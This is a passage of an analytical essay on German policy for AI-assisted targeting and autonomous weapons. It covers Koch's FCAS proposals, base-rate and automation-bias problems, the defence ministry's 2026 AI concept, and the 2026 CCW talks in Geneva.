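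This makes a threshold easier to defend as a minimum requirement for an attack than as permission for one. Somebody must still decide whether to attack once the threshold is met. Koch's wording allows this reading. But even a minimum needs an exact figure. He notes that military reporting already uses "probable" for anything above 90 per cent, so the word could allow for almost ten errors in 100.

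All these calculations assume that the stated probabilities are accurate. Of the objects marked "98 per cent", 98 in 100 must be correctly identified. A system can meet this standard in testing and fail it badly in use, even if the software does not change.

Suppose a recogniser flags 98 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of lorries. Engineers test it on 100 launchers and 100 lorries. It flags 98 launchers and 2 lorries, so 98 per cent of its flags are correct, and the engineers display that figure to the user. The air force then flies it over an area with 10 launchers and 490 lorries. On average, it flags 9.8 launchers and 9.8 lorries, so half its flags are now wrong, but the screen still shows 98 per cent.

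The cause is that launchers are rarer than in the test. Engineers can correct for this if they know roughly how rare launchers are, but a commander entering unfamiliar territory may not know. Snow, new camouflage or an unfamiliar type of lorry makes the problem worse by changing the 2 per cent itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment will produce confident but wrong outputs in another, and that neither operators nor current systems can reliably spot these failures.

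Deception is worse, because an enemy looks for cases in which the software fails. The working group acknowledged in the FCAS Forum's *AG Technical Responsibility Meeting Protocol* (2022) that clever camouflage can deceive target recognition. Once an enemy has found a disguise that works, the errors are no longer independent. The software might make ten mistakes in one afternoon, each with 98 per cent confidence, rather than two scattered over 100 attacks.

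Koch and Keisinger call for simulations, real-life tests and outside audits before such a system enters service. These could establish the conditions under which a percentage is valid. The display would then have to warn the user when the aircraft has left those conditions, which would be a more useful form of reflective assistance than a more precise percentage.

### Would the user notice?

No trial of the demonstrator with users appears to have been published. Its interface records users' reactions, but Osswald and colleagues report no participants, error rates or decision times. Koch's 2022 plan, in which users would find vehicles with and without AI support, could have been the basis of a good experiment. The working group had also rightly asked whether the tool reduces the error rate and whether it creates new errors.

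In his interview with Koch, General Rieks described the air force's test of a different AI system, used in operational planning. The operators reported that every suggestion matched what they would have chosen themselves. Rieks thought an adviser that only repeats what people already think is of little help. A more worrying possibility is that the operators agreed because they had already seen the suggestion. Asking them to choose first would have helped to show whether they would have made the same choices on their own.

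Psychologists call the tendency to follow a machine too readily automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using students in a simplified flight simulator. Students with an automated aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to report, compared with 3 per cent for those working without an aid. They followed its wrong recommendations about 65 per cent of the time, although reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

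This counts against Koch's dialogue, which is optional. Like the instruments, it makes correct information available to a user who may not look at it. Explanations do not necessarily help either. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI's answer. The 199 participants made choices about nutrition. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing explanations, but people liked the most effective ones least. An air force that chose its interface by asking pilots which they preferred might therefore choose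 one that is less effective at reducing overreliance.

One result from a follow-up study, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), supports Koch. Skitka and colleagues told some participants they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and these participants made fewer automation errors. Holding a person responsible may therefore improve the decision as well as settle who answers for it, provided the person knows beforehand that they will be held responsible and has time to check.

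None of these experiments tested trained military operators using modern target-recognition software, so the percentages will not carry over directly. The experiments do suggest changing the demonstrator so that, for at least some targets, the user sees the enlarged image and classifies the vehicle before the AI's label appears. The trainers should also insert known errors and count how many the user catches.

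The dialogue takes time, and Koch and Keisinger concede that it reaches its limits when there are too many objects or too little time. At 15 seconds each, twelve marked vehicles take three minutes. An SA-22 can fire within six seconds, but it would probably hit the uncrewed remote carrier first. Koch notes that uncrewed aircraft at least partly remove the problem of self-protection. Unless the launcher also threatens a crewed aircraft or people on the ground, an air force can accept the risk of losing the remote carrier and give the user those three minutes.

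## 2024 to 2026: the case for superior technology, new German rules and the Geneva talks

An air force can give its operators those three minutes only if it has uncrewed aircraft it can risk losing. That supports a claim Koch made in a 2024 interview with Ethics and Armed Forces. Asked why Europe needed FCAS, he said that anyone who does without superior technology gives up the ability to act responsibly.

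### The argument from superior technology

Koch did not spell out the reasoning behind his conclusion. He seems to assume that a country must be able to defend itself, that its likely opponents have advanced military AI, and that better technology lets soldiers see more and hit fewer people by mistake. He did call Chinese and Russian military research "extremely strong". General Rieks, interviewed with him, explained more of the reasoning. Rieks said that if Germany banned AI, he would have fulfilled his responsibility completely and would "lose every conflict". He also thought that more precise situation pictures help armed forces keep to ethical criteria.

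Koch himself cast doubt on the point about precision. He had long believed that algorithms would clear the fog of war and let armies achieve their goals with surgical precision. The war in Ukraine surprised him because it seemed to combine every kind of warfare from 1914 to the present and because, in his words, "the transparent battlefield in Ukraine is lethal". Drones make soldiers on both sides easy to find and so easy to kill. Each shot may be more accurate than before while deaths rise, because there are so many more targets.

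Koch concluded that responsible design had become urgent. He could add that neither side in Ukraine has the clear superiority he wants. But two opposing forces cannot both be superior. If each regards superiority as a condition of acting responsibly, each has a moral reason to outbuild the other, and the argument justifies an arms race.

The claim is also too strong as he worded it, because a poorly equipped force can still act responsibly. It can call off an attack when it cannot tell who is in a building. By holding back, it misses more opportunities than a better-equipped force would, and sometimes loses more of its own soldiers. Superior technology reduces these losses, which is a good reason to buy it.

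Rieks imagined AI running through a decision cycle in eight minutes instead of eight hours, and argued that people can stay in the loop precisely because software does the fast work. This can be true, but whether the saved time goes to human judgement depends on the opponent as much as on the design. Suppose analysis takes 50 minutes and the commander needs ten to think. Software that cuts the analysis to one minute reduces the total from 60 minutes to 11, and the commander still has ten. If the opponent acts within five minutes, however, the commander has less than four.

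In *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen*, an essay critical of German policy, Fersen (2026) recalls the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov. In September 1983, Petrov was slower than the computer that warned of incoming American missiles, but he correctly judged the warning to be a false alarm.

### After the joint fighter

Germany and France abandoned their joint fighter in June 2026 but said that work on the network would continue. Much of Koch's work should still apply, because it concerns software that any mix of crewed and uncrewed aircraft needs to fuse data, show users what remains unknown and check their choices against the rules.

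The decision has more effect on where the responsible person sits. Rieks had explained that the pilot in the crewed aircraft had to make the ultimate decision because nobody can guarantee a data link under jamming and cyberattack. A different fighter could serve as the crewed aircraft. If the operators sit on the ground instead, their link to the remote carriers will be longer and probably easier to disrupt, so commanders will have a stronger reason to let the carriers continue on their own.

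Fraunhofer carries on related research under another name, Future Air Combat Technologies (FACT). On its undated page of that title, it writes that the principle of responsibility "goes beyond concepts such as 'human-in-the-loop'". This is close to Koch's position, but Fraunhofer does not attribute it to him. On the same page, Fraunhofer promises effective human control "at all times", so it evidently sees no conflict between that promise and going beyond "human-in-the-loop".

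### The ministry's concept

The BMVg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), a concept paper numbered K-9000/102, has been in force since 9 April 2026. The ministry kept it classified for four months, according to Fersen, and released a public version on 13 August. The paper covers all the ministry's uses of AI, from office work to weapons.

"Human control is not to be equated with human interaction," the ministry writes. People are to take part in selecting and engaging targets whenever possible, but not every use of a weapon requires their involvement. How much they are involved depends on the operation, and may be less in air combat or at sea, which the ministry describes as far from civilians and civilian infrastructure, than in a city.

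The public summary sounds stricter. The Bundeswehr (2026) wrote in August that people would keep making the important decisions, with AI supporting them. The concept also contains this principle and describes AI as a tool, not an "autonomous decider". The passages are consistent only if "the important decision" means the decision to use a weapon within set limits. Koch's 2021 statements needed the same reading to be consistent.

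Germany and France have agreed on what people must do to keep "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The people involved must be trained, understand how the weapon works and be able to monitor its reliability. They must set and validate its rules of use, carry out legal reviews and answer for violations of the law. They must also precisely define each mission's goal, types of target, duration and area. For example, a mission might be limited to air-defence vehicles in one valley for the next 40 minutes.

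The list does not include the ability to stop the weapon. In 2016 the ministry had insisted that the operator of an uncrewed aircraft could intervene without delay. The new list begins with "among other things", so the ministry may still require this ability for particular systems, but here it treats it as less essential than training or testing. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper by the Bundestag's research service, does include monitoring and effective means of intervention among its criteria for human control. It discusses weapons that have lost their data link as a special case, but losing the link could be normal for remote carriers flying into heavy jamming.

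### Koch and the ministry compared

| Question | Koch, 2021 to 2022 | BMVg, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Must a person approve every attack? | No, automatic fire is acceptable in "certain situations" | No, but people take part whenever possible |
| What justifies less human involvement? | Mainly that people react too slowly | Mainly that civilians are far away |
| What limits the decision a person makes in advance? | An "overall decision" of unspecified size | Goal, types of target, duration and area |
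| Who answers for the result? | Always a distinct person | People in a chain of command, though one passage also allows a "system component" |

The new concept does roughly what Koch asked of the ministry in 2021, but he may not have influenced it. The ministry could have taken the idea from many other German experts or from allies such as the United States, where the Pentagon has asked for "appropriate levels of human judgment" since 2012.

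The two positions also rest on different reasons. Koch accepts less human involvement when there is too little time for it, and the ministry accepts it when there are hardly any civilians nearby. Both reasons apply to a frigate under missile attack on the high seas. But a drone hunting a warship in mid-ocean may have an hour to ask for approval, so only the ministry's reason would allow less human involvement there. When an automatic system defends a city against drones, people may be too slow to respond, but civilians are everywhere. Koch's reason then supports automatic fire, while the ministry's supports more human involvement. A rule requiring both reasons would be safer, but neither Koch nor the ministry has adopted one.

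Describing the air and the sea as "far from civilians" is also risky. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board, after the crew mistook it for an attacking fighter. The case shows that planners cannot assume the sky is free of civilians, though it is not an argument for human control as such, because people made the decision to fire.

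The ministry's wording on responsibility conflicts with Koch's distinction between "somebody" and "something". In a passage on documentation, it requires a "responsible person or system component" to be clearly named for every decision. Elsewhere the ministry places responsibility with people, so it probably only means that a log must show which module produced which output. It should still correct the phrase, because an investigator might otherwise find only a module's name in the log.

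Otherwise the documentation rules are among the best parts of the concept. The ministry wants unalterable records of inputs, outputs and changes to the system, and an identifier for each version of the model, the data and the settings. An investigator could use these to find out which software was running when an aircraft attacked the wrong lorry. If the records also name the officer who changed a setting, they would provide much of the information needed to divide responsibility among designers, planners and commanders as Koch does.

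The testing rules are also fairly demanding. Specialists who did not directly help to develop a system must validate it, and must do so again after significant changes. High-risk systems have to pass "zero-failure tests". These are weaker than their name suggests, because a system that is wrong in 1 per cent of cases has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 independent cases without an error (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even a perfect result on 300 cases therefore cannot comfortably rule out an error rate just under 1 per cent.

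The ministry also wants to update models during missions, once they have passed validation again. This makes Koch's analogy of the hunter and dog harder to apply, because the operator may have trained with a version that is no longer on the aircraft.

### Two examples and a dispute

The ministry gave the investigative newsroom Correctiv two examples of weapons acting without further human interaction. The first, reported by Eckert (2026) in *Autonome Waffen*, is a ship whose defences engage incoming missiles, drones or attack boats after a person has authorised them to do so. This matches Koch's frigate example except for the attack boats, an important addition because they have crews and can look like fishing boats. The second is "suppressive fire against enemy positions" to rescue isolated soldiers.

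Unlike missile defence, suppressive fire targets places where people are, to keep the enemy under cover. Some of those people may be wounded or trying to surrender. A commander may have excellent reasons to order such fire, as with artillery, but must judge the position before the firing starts. If software finds new positions during the rescue, nobody has judged them.

Eckert asked which steps of an attack a human must decide. A ministry spokeswoman answered that the decision to use military force stays with people, but that one could not say in general what human control means in practice. In 2020 the government had taken a firmer position, telling parliament that a person must decide on, control and answer for each use of a weapon, with its limits and conditions. That statement gave critics a clearer standard for judging the ministry, though even it can be read as referring to the mission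 as a whole.

Frank Sauer and Vanessa Vohs, of the Bundeswehr University in Munich, welcomed the change in the journal *Internationale Politik* in July 2026. In "Bye bye, human in the loop", they wrote that the ministry had produced an up-to-date concept, according to Fersen. There is a good case for this view, because the old formula, read strictly, was hard to reconcile with automatic missile defence. Sauer had also attended the first meeting of Koch's working group in 2019, so it is unsurprising that he and Koch share a vocabulary, but this does not show who influenced whom.

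Christoph Marischka, of the anti-militarist research group IMI, replied in August that such formulations are extremely rare in the literature and, in German, come almost entirely from one of the two authors. On this view, Sauer and Vohs were presenting a minority position as a consensus. Marischka also pointed out that Airbus and the German weapons company Helsing are among the supporters of the journal's publisher, and wrote that the concept lacks guard rails and clear restrictions.

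The complaint about guard rails is partly right. The ministry does set requirements for testing and records, and the mission frame is a restriction. But the ministry gives no maximum area or duration and names no kind of target that always needs a person's approval. A frame can cover one square kilometre for ten minutes or a whole province for a week, and either counts as "precise" if somebody writes down the coordinates. Fersen makes the related point that a person who sets a frame decides about categories and no longer about the individual the weapon finds.

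In *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg*, the lawyer Marxsen (2026) agrees that the idea of human control still needs to be defined more precisely, and wants Germany to press hard for international regulation. In December, the Social Democratic member of parliament Ralf Stegner called for clearer rules in view of the ministry's concept, according to the news report *Stegner fordert klarere Regeln für KI-Waffen* (2026).

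### What Germany wants to ban

Germany has supported a legally binding protocol to the CCW since at least 2024. In April 2026 the government told parliament that it distinguishes weapons with automated functions, weapons with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. It wants to ban only the last category. For the other two, Germany and France want all CCW members to commit to measures such as training, testing and mission frames.

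The effect of the ban depends on how the BMVg defines a lethal autonomous weapon system in a footnote to the concept. Under this definition, the system's main purpose is to use lethal force solely against persons. It must also perceive its surroundings and its own state, assess the situation, decide, act rationally, evaluate the result and learn from it, all "without any human influence and control".

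A weapon must meet all of these conditions to fall under the German definition. A remote carrier that searches a valley for SA-22 launchers and attacks them without human approval could fail three of them. It is excluded because its targets are vehicles, even though it will kill the crews. It also does not learn if engineers froze its software before take-off, and it is not free of human influence if an officer chose the valley. Under the Red Cross definition, it is still an autonomous weapon.

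Hardly any air force would want a weapon that meets the German definition. Rieks told Ethics and Armed Forces that sending something uncontrollable into battle makes no operational sense, even for someone indifferent to ethics. Germany would therefore give up almost nothing by accepting the ban. The ban might still restrain others, since the ministry expects opponents to hand more and more decisions to fully autonomous systems. But a reckless government could avoid it as easily as a careful one, by setting a boundary on a map.

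### Geneva, September and November 2026

The CCW's expert group held the last session of its mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. After a night of negotiation, it adopted a text by consensus on the Saturday morning. The text is not binding, but it could serve as a basis for treaty negotiations if the review conference in November decided to open them. According to Fersen, the United States and Russia pressed for softer wording into the night, and Washington wanted latitude above all on the exercise of human judgement. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters that three years of work had been considerably weakened in the last hours, including the definition of an autonomous weapon and the protections for civilians.

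Germany joined the consensus. According to Eckert, it had also argued in Geneva that permanent direct human control is unnecessary. That position matches Germany's own new rules.

The review conference opened on 16 November and overran into Saturday the 21st. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. Germany supported a protocol but did not sponsor the proposal, which failed. The parties instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They left open whether any future measures would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

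Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stresses that the diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the outcome a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are defensible. A mandate to "elaborate" is a little stronger than one to "discuss", because it lets delegates draft an agreement. But the CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block the result in 2028, and they have not settled whether the draft should be a treaty. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by the end of 2026.

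### Where Koch stands

Koch's criticism of the human in the loop is fairly close to the German government's position, and he agrees with the United States that the right amount of human involvement varies. But the United States wants more freedom to develop autonomous weapons. Koch would set considerably more conditions on automation, including public and verifiable checks on whether people can control it and who is accountable for it.

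Stop Killer Robots wants a binding treaty and is unlikely to accept safeguards that a defence ministry designs and certifies for itself. Koch's works from 2020 to 2024 deal mainly with such internal safeguards in design, testing, training and command. A treaty could require them, so the two approaches are compatible in principle. The campaigners doubt whether armed forces would keep to these safeguards under pressure if no outside law required it.

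In 2021 the Red Cross recommended that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and those that target human beings. Koch should agree about unpredictable weapons, since he rejects uncontrollable technology. For the remaining autonomous weapons, the Red Cross proposed limiting their targets, duration, area and scale, allowing their use only where there are no civilians, and requiring a human supervisor who can intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

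Koch's frigate could probably meet all these limits on the high seas. A remote carrier hunting launchers in a valley full of traffic could not meet them because civilians are present, and it would also lose its supervisor if the radio link broke. Under the ministry's concept, the traffic is a reason for more human involvement but does not prohibit the attack. Koch's 2021 principle would permit the attack if it fell under "certain situations" and a distinct person was responsible for it.
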